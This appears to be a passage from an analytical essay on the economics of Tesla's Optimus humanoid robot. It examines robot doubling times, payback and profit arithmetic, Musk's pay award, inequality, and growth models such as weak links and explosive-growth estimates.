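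The estimate leaves out the mines and power stations that supply factories with materials and electricity. These generally need more equipment for each dollar of output than factories do. It also leaves out the share of the factories' output that would have to replace worn-out equipment.

The second method estimates how long a robot would take to earn back its cost. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains a similar calculation, in which a robot that replaces a worker on $50,000 a year brings in at least $250,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in about five months. Hadshar and Davidson first reach the same figure, then lengthen it to between one and two years, and finally shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the expensive engineers who now design and manage production. They trust this method less than the first, with good reason, since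 money can buy a robot only if somebody has the capacity to make it, and each robot would earn less as robots became common.

They estimate in their main text that the first doubling would take about a year, but in an appendix that allows for real-world complications they put it at "a few years". They expect growth to speed up after that, because manufacturers get better at making things as they make more of them. They estimate from the record of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every third doubling, nine doublings, a 512-fold increase, would take a little over five years instead of nine.

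Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Hadshar and Davidson suggest, as an upper limit, that robots might eventually do so in days or weeks. Davidson also discusses the case for weekly doubling in a later podcast with MacAskill, *When will AI transform the physical world?* The comparison is weak evidence about machines like Optimus, because a rat grows from food that other organisms have already turned into protein and fat, whereas a robot factory has to start with rock.

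### Objections and replies

One objection in the discussion below *The Industrial Explosion* was that mines take much longer to open than robot factories. Exploration and study often take more than ten years, planning and permits almost two more, and construction about two and a half. One author replied that the number of robots could still double every year while companies opened eight times as many mines every three years, as long as enough robots worked on the mines. This addresses construction, but companies would have to find the deposits and order the mines years before they knew whether the robots would arrive.

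The most convincing objection concerns energy. According to a review that one reader cited, a solar panel takes one to four years to produce as much energy as it took to make. The reader concluded that a solar-powered factory could not copy itself faster than that. This limit is slightly too strict, because new panels can start contributing before the old ones have produced all the energy used to make them. If all the electricity went into making panels, their number could double in about eight months using the one-year figure, or almost three years using the four-year figure. But the panels also have to power the mines and factories. If that took half the electricity, doubling would take about 17 months or five and a half years, respectively.

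Another reader replied that nothing in physics requires such long payback times, since duckweed, a floating plant that also runs on sunlight, can double in a couple of days. That may be right about the distant future, but Hadshar and Davidson's estimate of a one-year doubling assumes today's technology.

The essay's estimate also assumes, as one of its authors pointed out, that the robots' owners put everything the robots produce into building more. Today people consume about 80% of what the economy produces and invest the rest. If that continued, doubling would take five years instead of one.

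Binder has since made a more careful estimate. His method, set out in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, uses official tables of what nearly 400 American industries buy from one another and how much equipment each one has. It then applies von Neumann's technique for finding the fastest rate at which such a system can grow when it reinvests everything. With robots at $30,000 each and factories running at emergency levels, Binder gets a doubling time of about ten and a half months. This rises to 20 months if owners reinvest only half of the output, and to nearly two years if the system uses no fossil fuels.

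These results support Hadshar and Davidson's estimate, although both assume that machines have already replaced every worker in the supply chain. They also describe an economy already reorganised to make machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* finds that the United States could not switch to this at once, because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal.

One of Binder's readers suspected that chips would be the real bottleneck, since chip factories are extremely complex and take years to expand. Binder replied that chip-making accounts for a small share of the equipment an automated economy would need, so the economy could make up for the delays by building more chip factories earlier. The reader still doubted that money could speed up such a complicated industry so easily. Tesla's own schedule partly supports the reader. The company expects its Terafab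 to need more than a year to go from the first machines to volume production, and the machines will come from other companies.

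## Would a robot earn back its cost, and who would keep the profit?

Optimus could make a lot of money without ever building another robot, as long as its work is worth more than the robot costs to buy and run. Musk predicted in October 2025 that each robot would be five times as productive as a person. That would easily be enough, but it would be very hard to achieve. A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year, so the robot would have to do 10,000 hours' worth of work in a year, which has only 8,760 hours. Even working without a break, it would have to be about 14% faster than a person.

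### Musk's figures

At Tesla's "We, Robot" event in October 2024, Musk said that Optimus should eventually cost $20,000 to $30,000. On an earnings call in January 2025, he said it could bring in "north of $10 trillion in revenue" and would in the long run be "overwhelmingly the value of the company", according to the transcript in Steiner's *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus* (2025). By July his revenue estimate was $30 trillion. eWeek's *Elon Musk Predicts $30 Trillion From Tesla’s Robots, Calls AI ‘Supersonic Tsunami’* (2025) reports that he multiplied a billion robots a year by about $30,000 each, said he was "just guessing", and conceded that Tesla was a long way from making that many. Axios' *Musk* reports that in September he predicted Optimus would eventually provide 80% of Tesla's value.

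At $30,000 a robot, Tesla would have to sell 333 million robots a year to reach $10 trillion in revenue. That is more than three times the number of cars, trucks and buses the world makes each year. To reach $30 trillion, it would have to sell a billion a year, which would take 100 plants the size of the one it is building in Texas. That revenue would equal 60% of what the world spends on human labour each year, which eWeek puts at $50 trillion, citing the analyst Shay Boloor's estimate.

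### The robots in Musk's pay award

In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders tied part of Musk's pay to robots. Under the terms in Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), he can earn 12 blocks of shares over ten years, each worth about 1% of the company. Each block requires Tesla to reach a set market value, from $2 trillion for the first to $8.5 trillion for the last, and Musk to have met a set number of 12 operating goals. One goal is to deliver a million robots. The others include a million robotaxis in service and eight earnings targets, the highest of which is $400 billion in a year before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items. The whole award would be worth nearly $1 trillion if Tesla met every target, according to the pay consultancy Meridian's *Tesla Shareholders Approve 2025 CEO Performance Award* (2025).

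The eleventh block of shares requires any 11 of the 12 goals, so Musk could earn all but the last block without meeting the goal of delivering a million robots. The robots don't have to be humanoids either, because Tesla defines a "Bot" as any product other than a vehicle that moves and uses AI. If government restrictions on robots or their supply chain seriously harm Tesla's chances of meeting the robot goal, Musk can still earn shares after three years based on the company's market value. China's licences for magnets might count as such a restriction.

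The agreement's definition of a delivered robot could affect Tesla's business plan. A robot counts as delivered when someone outside the company first gets control of it. A car also counts when Tesla uses it as its own robotaxi, but the agreement has no such rule for robots. An Optimus that stays in Tesla's factories therefore probably wouldn't count, although the board has some freedom to use a similar measure.

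Robots would matter much more for the earnings targets. Tesla earned $13 billion on this measure when the board designed the award, according to Meridian. If Tesla earned $10,000 on each robot, it would have to sell 40 million a year to earn $400 billion from robots alone.

### The buyer's sum

A factory owner deciding whether to buy a robot can estimate what it is worth each year like this:

**(p × H × w) − c**

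Here p is the robot's productivity relative to a person, H is the hours it works, w is the hourly cost of human work, and c is the yearly cost of upkeep and supervision. Suppose the robot costs $30,000, works 5,000 hours a year at half a person's speed, and replaces work that costs $30 an hour. Before upkeep and supervision, it does $75,000 of work a year and pays for itself in about five months. At a tenth of a person's speed, it does $15,000 of work a year and takes two years to pay for itself.

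The $30 wage is close to the average for an American production worker, though benefits bring an employer's spending to about $45 an hour. UBTech estimates that its robot is 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at some tasks, so half a person's productivity is the top of the current range. The 5,000 hours are the most doubtful of these inputs. Musk told Patel that the best early use for robots would be "any 24/7 operation", where three shifts would easily provide that many hours. But Figure AI's robots at BMW ran for only 1,250 hours in about 11 months, or roughly 1,400 a year.

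Nobody appears to have published how long a working humanoid lasts or what its repairs cost, so any figure for upkeep is only an illustration. The earlier example of hand motors that each have a 1% chance of failing in a month implies about one failure every 1,200 hours. If each failure costs $800 for a motor and its gears, plus a technician's time, repairs come to about $1 an hour. One person paid $30 an hour to look after ten robots adds $3 an hour for each. Electricity hardly matters: at 300 watts, 5,000 hours would cost less than $200. With repairs and supervision at $4 an hour, the sum looks like this:

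| Productivity relative to a person | Value of a year's work | Payback before upkeep | Left after upkeep | Payback after upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $75,000 | 5 months | $55,000 | 7 months |
| 30% | $45,000 | 8 months | $25,000 | 14 months |
| 10% | $15,000 | 2 years | −$5,000 | Never |

A robot that works at a tenth of a person's speed goes from a slow investment to a permanent loss, mostly because of the cost of supervision. Even at half a person's speed, a robot does only $15 of work an hour, so if one person has to watch every two robots, the supervisor's wage uses up the $30 an hour they earn together.

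The number of hours a robot works matters nearly as much. At 1,400 hours a year, the robot in the middle row would earn $7,000 after upkeep and take more than four years to pay for itself. It might not last that long, and a better one would almost certainly be on sale by then.

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that rapid progress costs a machine's owner money, because next year's model makes this year's less valuable. Musk predicts that the cost of Optimus will fall very quickly once robots build robots, which gives buyers a reason to worry about this. If the price will drop from $30,000 to $20,000 in a year, a factory saves $10,000 by waiting. It should still buy now if the robot would earn $25,000 in the meantime, but wait if the robot would earn $7,000. Early sales therefore depend on finding customers who can keep a robot busy day and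 night.

### The seller's sum

A million robots a year at $30,000 each would bring Tesla $30 billion in annual revenue. The company took in $28.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), an article from the technology news desk of the Chinese company Tencent. Filling the Fremont line with paying orders would therefore raise Tesla's annual revenue by about a quarter, which would make Optimus a very successful product but not an unlimited source of money.

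The profit depends on what the robot costs to make. On the October 2026 call, 苏 reports, Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said it was too early to judge whether Optimus would meet its target cost, but that the cost was approaching the level Tesla had discussed for the Cybercab. He gave no figure, but Musk said in 2024 that he expected the Cybercab to cost less than $30,000. If Optimus costs close to $30,000 to make, Tesla will make very little by selling it for that price. If Tesla gets the cost down to $20,000, selling a million robots a year would yield $10 billion in annual profit, slightly less than Tesla now spends on research and development.

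So for Musk's larger claims to hold, Tesla would have to make far more robots or charge for them differently. It could keep the robots and sell their work. If it rented out an Optimus for 5,000 hours a year at $10 an hour, it would take in $50,000 a year, or $250,000 over five years, compared with $30,000 from a single sale. A company that made a million robots a year and kept each for five years would have five million at work, bringing in $250 billion a year, more than twice Tesla's current revenue. Musk plans something similar for Cybercabs, most of which he says Tesla will own and run.

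But Tesla would have to pay for the robots long before they earned anything. Building a million a year at $20,000 each would cost $20 billion a year, as much as all of its capital spending in 2026. Tesla would also take over the customer's risks. If a factory has only 1,400 hours of work for the robot, or its hands keep breaking, Tesla loses the money.

### What competition would do to the price

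Tesla could charge $10 an hour only if customers had no cheaper robot to rent. A $30,000 robot that works 5,000 hours a year for five years costs $1.20 per hour of work. Repairs and supervision add $4, bringing the total to $5.20. If several companies can make equally good robots at that cost, they will undercut Tesla and one another until the price is only a little above $5.20.

A robot working at half a person's speed takes two hours to do an hour of human work, so work that used to cost a factory $30 would then cost about $10.40. The factory saves nearly $20, and the robot maker earns little more than an ordinary return on its investment. If the factory's competitors have robots too, it will have to cut its prices, and its customers will get most of the gain. Something similar happened with solar panels, whose price fell by about 90% in the 2010s. Buyers did very well, while many manufacturers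 went bankrupt.

Musk expects competition. At an investment forum in Washington in November 2025, he said that Tesla would pioneer humanoids but that "there will be many other companies" making them, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Claims Money Won’t Exist in the Future*. China already has more than 150 such companies. This does a good deal to support Mowshowitz's doubt about why Musk in particular should profit, though Unitree's estimated gross margin of 67% shows that a robot maker can earn a lot while the market is young.

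### What could protect Tesla's profit?

Tesla's best hope of keeping the profit is better software. Suppose every other company's robot works at 40% of a person's speed and costs $5.20 an hour to own and run. Customers of those companies then pay $13 for the work a person does in an hour. If Optimus worked at 80% of a person's speed for the same hourly cost, Tesla could charge up to $10.40 for an hour of its time and keep half. That would be $26,000 a year from each robot, but only until another company's software was as good.

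Data could keep Tesla ahead, because working robots record experience that improves the software, which helps Tesla sell more of them. So far, though, Chinese companies have delivered far more humanoids to customers. Patents on the robot's hand or actuators might slow competitors for some years, although engineers can often design around them.

Musk told Patel that the most valuable companies have digital output, which fits the view that software is important. He said Nvidia sends files to Taiwan and Apple sends files to China, and other companies make the products. In both cases, most of the profit goes to the designer. This seems hard to reconcile with Tesla's decision to make so much of Optimus itself, unless the manufacturing turns out to be the part that nobody else can copy.

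A shortage of chips or magnets would also keep robot prices above cost, because competitors could not build enough robots to bring prices down. But much of the extra money would go to whoever owns the scarce input, such as a chipmaker or a magnet plant. The Terafab would let Tesla keep some of that money. The American ban on new foreign robots may also help Tesla, at the expense of American factories that would pay more for their robots.

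### The investors' arguments

Enthusiasts start from the size of the market. If the world spends $50 trillion a year on labour, a company that captured 1% of it would take in $500 billion, more than four times Tesla's current revenue. But much of the enthusiasm for Tesla is about robotaxis. A few days before Musk said Optimus would make up 80% of Tesla's value, the investment firm ARK Invest said robotaxis could account for 90% of it by 2029, Axios reports. ARK's forecast would leave at most a tenth for robots, so the two shares can't both be right for the same year.

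Fred Lambert of the electric-car site Electrek called Tesla's plan a "smorgasbord of AI promises" and said its humanoid could not even serve popcorn. Before the vote on Musk's pay, the Canadian shareholder group SHARE (2025) urged investors to reject the award, citing weak results and a share price that had fallen by more than half between its 2024 peak and April 2025. Laura Montoya, New Mexico's state treasurer, called the award "unconscionable", according to an article that Tesla filed with regulators. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, answered that Musk would get nothing if he missed the goals. More than 75% of the votes cast were in favour, although both of the main shareholder advisory firms had recommended voting against the award.

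Tesla's share price may be a bigger problem for investors than doubts about the robot. In July 2025 the shares cost about 180 times the company's expected earnings for the year, eWeek reports. In October 2026 they closed at $386 on the day Tesla announced quarterly earnings of 22 cents a share. At that rate Tesla would earn 88 cents a share in a year, so investors were paying more than 400 times annual earnings. Some of that price is for robotaxis and batteries, but a good part of it must be for robots that Tesla has not begun to sell. Someone who buys the shares now could lose money even if Optimus becomes a profitable product.

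### Who would own the robots?

Competition spreads the gains through lower prices, which help people only if they have money to spend. Competition could also hold down wages, because a factory that can get an hour's work from robots for $10.40 has little reason to pay a person $30 for the same job. People who own robots, or shares in companies that do, would gain income as others lost it.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published about five weeks before the Musk interview came out, the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel consider how far this could go. They begin with the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital (machines, buildings and everything else productive except labour) has needed people to use it. A third hammer is not much use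 to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, the return on it fell and wages rose, which kept inequality from growing without limit.

Robots that can do any job would remove that check, because they would remain useful however many there were. Nearly all income would eventually go to the owners of capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. If all income came from capital, income would become at least as unequal as wealth is now. The highest Gini coefficient recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

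About 42% of Americans own no shares, and the poorest half hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which does not fund robot production. Tesla is a partial exception, because anyone with a brokerage account can invest in Optimus by buying the company's shares. Small investors hold more than 40% of them, nearly double the rate at most other big technology companies. But these are still people with money to invest, and Musk's award could give him up to another 12% of the company.

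Trammell and Patel recommend a steep tax on large fortunes and inheritances, and they think countries would have to agree on it. Investors can already move money to avoid tax, and robot factories would make this easier because they would not need a local workforce. If an owner starts putting all new investment in a low-tax country, that country takes around a decade to hold twice as much of the owner's capital as the high-tax one when capital earns 5% a year, but only a year when it earns 100%.

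Albrecht objects that they jump to an extreme. For labour's share of income to fall to zero, machines would have to be better value than people at every task, or capital would have to keep growing forever without its returns falling too low to be worth the investment. He finds it plausible that capital's share could rise from about 30% to 60% or 70% and then settle. He argues that a tax on capital would hurt workers while they are still needed, because businesses would buy fewer machines and each worker would produce and earn less.

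Albrecht's intermediate case fits Optimus much better for the foreseeable future. Even Musk guesses that version 3 would leave most of the human work in a Gigafactory to people, who would still earn wages. But even a doubling of capital's share of income to 60% would be a huge transfer from workers to owners, and Albrecht gives little reason to think it would be tolerable.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows from the assumptions but finds the assumptions absurd. If AI can do everything better than people, he doubts that people would stay in control of it or that anyone would respect their property rights for long. He is less troubled by inequality itself. In a world that rich, a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort, and he would not mind if other people owned galaxies. But he takes seriously the danger that great wealth could turn into political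 power and stop a government from collecting even that tax.

### "Universal high income"

Musk's answer to the loss of wages is a "universal high income". He proposed it at a technology conference in Paris in 2024 without explaining how it would work, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional*. At the Washington forum in November 2025, he said that robots would eliminate poverty, that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years, and that money would eventually stop being relevant. About two weeks before the forum, Tesla's shareholders had approved his award of up to a trillion dollars.

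Gizmodo objects that greater efficiency does not redistribute anything, and that Musk never says who would pay people once they stopped working. The economist Samuel Solomon told Rogelberg that finding the political will for such payments is a separate problem from building the technology. The economist Ioana Marinescu agrees with Musk that full automation is coming but doubts his timeline, because robots are still expensive and most are highly specialised.

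Paying $20,000 a year to each of America's 342 million people would cost about $6.8 trillion a year. If each robot earned its owner $25,000 a year after upkeep, as in the middle row of the table, and the government took 40% of that, it would collect $10,000 per robot. Funding the payments would then require about 684 million working robots, or two for every person. Tesla's plants in Fremont and Texas would take 62 years to make that many at their full planned speed, even if none wore out.

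Competition would make this tax harder to rely on, because it would push the owner's $25,000 down towards an ordinary return on a $30,000 machine. People would then receive the gains as cheaper goods. A government could tax spending instead, or set the payment lower, since each dollar would buy more. Either way, it would have to pass the tax while robot owners were getting richer and workers were losing bargaining power because employers needed them less.

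## How far could self-building robots expand the economy?

Invented growth rates can illustrate how the three exponentials that Musk described to Patel multiply. Suppose the software's intelligence doubles every 12 months, the chips' power every 18 months and the robot's dexterity every 24 months. Because growth rates add when quantities multiply, the robot's usefulness would go through 1/12 + 1/18 + 1/24 = 13/72 of a doubling each month. It would therefore double about every five and a half months and grow about 4.5-fold in a year.

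If the number of robots also doubled every year, their combined usefulness would double in less than four months. This would be extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth, because the doubling time would stay constant.

### When growth speeds up

Growth is faster than exponential only if the growth rate itself rises. A simple equation for this is:

**yearly increase in X = g × X^Φ**

X is the size of the economy or of the robot workforce, starting at 1, and g is the initial growth rate. Φ (phi) measures how strongly X's growth depends on its size. If Φ is 1, X grows by the same percentage every year. If Φ is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months, the third takes three months, and X becomes infinite after two years. No real economy or workforce can become infinite, so some limit missing from the equation must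 eventually slow growth.

Using robots to build robots does not by itself push Φ above 1. If each new robot always takes 2,000 robot-hours to make, a fleet of a thousand grows at the same percentage rate as a fleet of a million. The rate rises if production experience reduces the work needed per robot as the fleet grows, or if AI does research that improves the next generation. Musk seems to expect both, since he predicts rapidly falling robot costs and told Patel that an AI could run thousands of chip-design programs at once.

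The multiplication is also open to doubt. A robot that cannot hold a small screw does not get better at assembling gearboxes by becoming more intelligent. For a job like that, usefulness is closer to the smallest of the three factors than to their product. If it were the product, intelligence and chips alone would still double it about every seven months, even if dexterity stopped improving. Economists disagree about the whole economy for much the same reason. They differ on how far plenty of one thing can make up for a shortage of another.

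### Land, copper and sunlight

Collison objected that labour is only one of the four factors of production (the others are traditionally land, capital and enterprise). Musk agreed that growth would have limits but said they were very far off. He said that harnessing a millionth of the Sun's energy would mean an economy 100,000 times the size of today's, give or take a factor of ten.

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Musk's millionth of that is about 4 × 10²⁰ watts, some 20 million times the roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts people use now. If the economy grew in step with its energy supply, his figure of 100,000 would be too low by a factor of 200, well outside his margin of error. It would be right only if each dollar of output took 200 times as much energy as it does now.

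But the comparison does not apply to an economy on Earth. A millionth of the Sun's output is more than 2,000 times all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Even perfectly efficient panels at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need about 550 times the area of the Earth's surface to collect it. If the panels weighed only 100 grams per square metre, launching them would take 28 million years at a million tonnes a year, a rate SpaceX is working towards. This may be why Musk, in the Cheeky Pint transcript, also hopes for a mass driver on the Moon, an electromagnetic launcher that would throw cargo into space.

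The limits on Earth are much closer. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth. With more common figures for sunlight and energy use, the ratio is closer to 9,000. Heat would become a problem long before that. At 60 times present use, energy from nuclear plants or satellites would warm the Earth about as strongly as the carbon dioxide people have added so far. Solar panels on the ground largely avoid this because they use sunlight that would reach the Earth anyway.

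Land leaves less room for growth. Towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand nearly 70-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu round this to a hundredfold. An economy growing at 30% a year would reach that hundredfold limit in under 18 years if its land use grew in proportion to its output, though taller buildings would delay this.

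Collison's example of copper looks worse at first. Miners produce about 23 million tonnes a year, and known reserves are about a billion tonnes. An economy 100 times as large that used copper in the same proportion would use them up in about five months. Companies would recycle more, find new deposits and switch to aluminium where they could, as electricity companies already do for overhead lines. Still, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* includes the objection that the world does not have enough of the resources it now uses to produce even 30 times as much. Its author expects an intelligence explosion but points out that rich economies already struggle to keep growing at 3%.

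Physical limits therefore rule out Musk's 100,000-fold economy on Earth, but they leave room for the economy to grow tenfold or more. They do little to determine how fast it could grow. A 100,000-fold increase would take about 390 years at 3% annual growth, 120 years at 10% and 44 years at 30%.

### If robots could do every job

The usual starting point for economists is an equation for how much an economy produces:

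**Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7**

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponents roughly match the shares of income that go to owners of capital and to workers. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, but doubling the machines alone raises it by only 23%, because there are not enough people to use them. Countries therefore cannot grow indefinitely just by building more machines.

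A robot that can do any job changes this, because investors can then add to L as well as K. Output and the stock of workers and machines can grow together at a steady rate, even with no improvement in technology. Erdil and Besiroglu worked out what it would take for this growth to exceed 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth and about ten times the usual rate. The condition is:

**cost of replacing one worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)**

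Here s is the share of output that people save and invest. If they invest 20%, roughly the American rate, a machine that replaces one worker must cost no more than about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the computing power to match a human brain would cost about that much in 2023, though they stressed that the estimate could easily be ten times too low. They left out the cost of a robot body.

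Their equation can be applied to Optimus. A $30,000 robot that works 5,000 hours a year at half a person's speed does the work of 1.25 people, so it costs $24,000 per worker replaced. If 20% of output were invested, the economy would grow by about 22% a year before accounting for wear. If robots last five years and other capital loses 5% of its value a year, growth falls to about 7%. With the same wear, investing 40% of output, as some East Asian countries have done, would raise growth to about 28%. So even robots that could do everything would not guarantee explosive growth if they wore out quickly and their owners spent most of the proceeds.

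Research could make growth accelerate. Everyone can use an idea at once, unlike a machine, so a better gear design improves every robot. Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that new ideas get harder to find. On those estimates, doubling research eventually raises productivity by about 25%. If an economy doubles its robots, machines and research, its output then rises 2.5-fold. That is more than enough to supply the next doubling, so each doubling comes sooner than the last.

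Fixed resources such as land weaken this effect. Growth can accelerate if β + 0.32 > 1, where β measures how much output depends on things that investment can increase, and 0.32 is the return to research. In this kind of equation, land and other fixed resources would have to account for nearly a third of production to prevent acceleration, and they account for much less today. But the equation allows robots and machines to make up for scarce land without limit, which is doubtful.

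### Essential tasks

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat production as a long list of tasks, each of which is needed. In such an economy, growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". A simplified version of the equation is:

**Y^ρ = a₁X₁^ρ + a₂X₂^ρ + …, where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ**

Each X is the amount of one task that people or machines complete, and each a is that task's importance. The crucial number is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is above 1, enough of one task can replace the others, but if it is below 1, every task is essential.

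Suppose making a robot consists of two equally important tasks, machining and inspection, and σ is one half. Free and unlimited machining would then double the output of finished robots, and only better inspection could raise it further.

The economist William Baumol noticed the same pattern in whole economies in 1967. Farms became so productive that food got cheap and farming shrank as a share of the economy. Spending shifted towards services such as teaching, where productivity rises slowly. Automation can therefore spread for decades without growth speeding up, because the economy depends more and more on whatever people have not yet automated. But if machines learn to do every task, including research, growth in the model can accelerate without limit.

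### Nordhaus's search for early signs

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize, looked for evidence that such an acceleration was already under way. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, argued that the key question was whether information technology could substitute for other inputs. One relationship explains his approach:

**growth = capital's share of income × growth of capital + labour's share × growth of labour**

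"Capital" here includes improvements in quality, so a computer twice as fast counts as two computers. Suppose capital grows by 10% a year and labour does not grow at all. If capital's share is 40%, the economy grows by 4%. If σ is above 1, the share rises as capital becomes more plentiful, and at 80% the economy grows by 8%. Growth therefore accelerates even though technology improves at a constant rate. Nordhaus set σ at 1.25 in the example described in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*.

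He derived six signs that should appear as an economy approaches this kind of take-off, and the data contradicted four of them. Productivity growth should have been speeding up, for instance, but it was slowing. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post, summarises his conclusion as no singularity before 2100.

One of his signs has since become a little more favourable. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that capital's share of American business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, but at that pace it would take roughly 150 more years to reach 100%. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) shows that computers' share of the economy has stayed at only a few per cent since the 1980s, because their prices fell about as fast as people found uses for them.

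The tests are better at ruling out a take-off that has already begun than one that starts later. Because the last few tasks that machines learn matter most, growth could look normal until shortly before it exploded. Syverson (2026) writes that nobody can yet be certain whether AI is affecting productivity across the economy.

### How likely is explosive growth?

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They reached this estimate after considering nine objections, including regulation, scarce resources and people's preference for goods and services provided by other people, and finding none of them decisive.

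One of the objections they took most seriously is that physical work may prove much harder to automate than office work, which could spread the gains over so many years that growth never becomes explosive. A 10,000-fold increase in output over 80 years, for example, would be only about 12% a year. They thought a delay that long was implausible and put the slowest case at roughly 30 to 40 years. Their argument rests mainly on how fast computing power grows and software improves, which is weak evidence of how long it takes to make a durable robot hand.

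They also calculated what would happen if machines could do 90% of tasks at almost no cost and people and other resources moved to the remaining 10%. With σ at one half, output would rise a hundredfold. This would be explosive growth even if it were spread over 17 years. The result depends heavily on the share of tasks left over. If machines could do only 75% of tasks, the same formula would give a 16-fold rise.

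China's growth supports the view that factories and equipment can expand quickly. Its economy grew by around 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% in its best years. But China was copying technology that other countries had already developed, and it had hundreds of millions of people who could move from farms to factories.

### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, have made the most detailed recent case that growth would speed up slowly. They call tasks that hold back everything else weak links. Their first calculation asks what would happen if some of today's work suddenly became free and unlimited. If that work accounts for a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of:

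**(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))**

The table applies this formula to two of their examples, software and cognitive work (anything a person could do remotely at a computer). The last row applies it to Musk's promise of AI and robots that do all human work.

| Free and unlimited work | Share of the economy | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
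| Cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| All human work | 67% | 1.6 times | 3 times | 27 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, unlimited free labour would make the economy only 60% larger at first, because the existing machines, buildings and mines would limit output. The robots could then build more of these, but that could take many years, and Musk's claim that physical robots bring "essentially unlimited capability" leaves out this step.

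Land is different because robots cannot make more of it. If land and other fixed resources earn a tenth of income, unlimited supplies of everything else would make the economy 2.7 times as large with σ at 0.3, and ten times as large with σ at 0.5. Beyond that, the economy could grow only by using those fixed resources better. This makes Collison's objection more serious than the map of built-up areas suggests.

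The right value of σ is disputed. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily American businesses can replace labour with capital. These are higher than 0.3 but measure something slightly different, so both sets of numbers could be right. A business can respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, which makes labour look easier to replace across the business than it is within any single task.

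The formula also assumes that people whose work AI takes over do nothing else. If everyone whose cognitive work was automated moved to physical work, and was as good at it as the people already there, the gain would be about 48% instead of the 19% that *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) cites as a reason to expect modest growth. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that resources do move, so their hundredfold increase is ten times what this formula gives for the same σ.

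### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then built a model in which automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. They fitted it to American history in two ways. In the first, AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed at its present rate. In the second, machines in every industry improve as fast as computers have. In the latest version, which Jones presented in May 2026, growth in income per person reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040.

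In the earlier version of the second case, published in March, Φ is about 2.06 and growth (g) starts at 4.2% a year. The simple equation for self-feeding growth gives infinite income after 1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × g), or about 22 years. The full simulation takes nearly 40 years because weak links slow growth. If people always have to do 3% of the tasks, growth never explodes. It eventually drops to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

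An obvious weak point in their historical evidence is that it relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks each industry had automated in each decade, because nobody has a record. Using these estimates, they found that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across American business. If automation spread at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points. Their dates therefore depend on ChatGPT's estimates, although the general idea of weak links does not.

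History fits the first scenario better. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electrification, the car and the internet. Conversable Economist repeats Jones's point that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner's productivity has risen far less. However, none of those inventions could do most of what a person does, so past growth is a poor guide to the effect of a machine that could.

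In *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, a July 2026 reply to Jones, Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, expecting automation to arrive earlier than even Jones's fastest case allows. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces the wider disagreement largely to weak links, which economists treat as serious constraints.

The dispute over Optimus is about which tasks would be left for people. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten class. A robot with excellent hands could do the rewiring and might help with the patient. Parents may still want a person to run the kindergarten class, even if a robot could do it. Because Musk's robots are aimed at physical weak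 links, they matter more to growth than another improvement in software would. But by Musk's own guess, version 3 of Optimus would leave most of those links in place.

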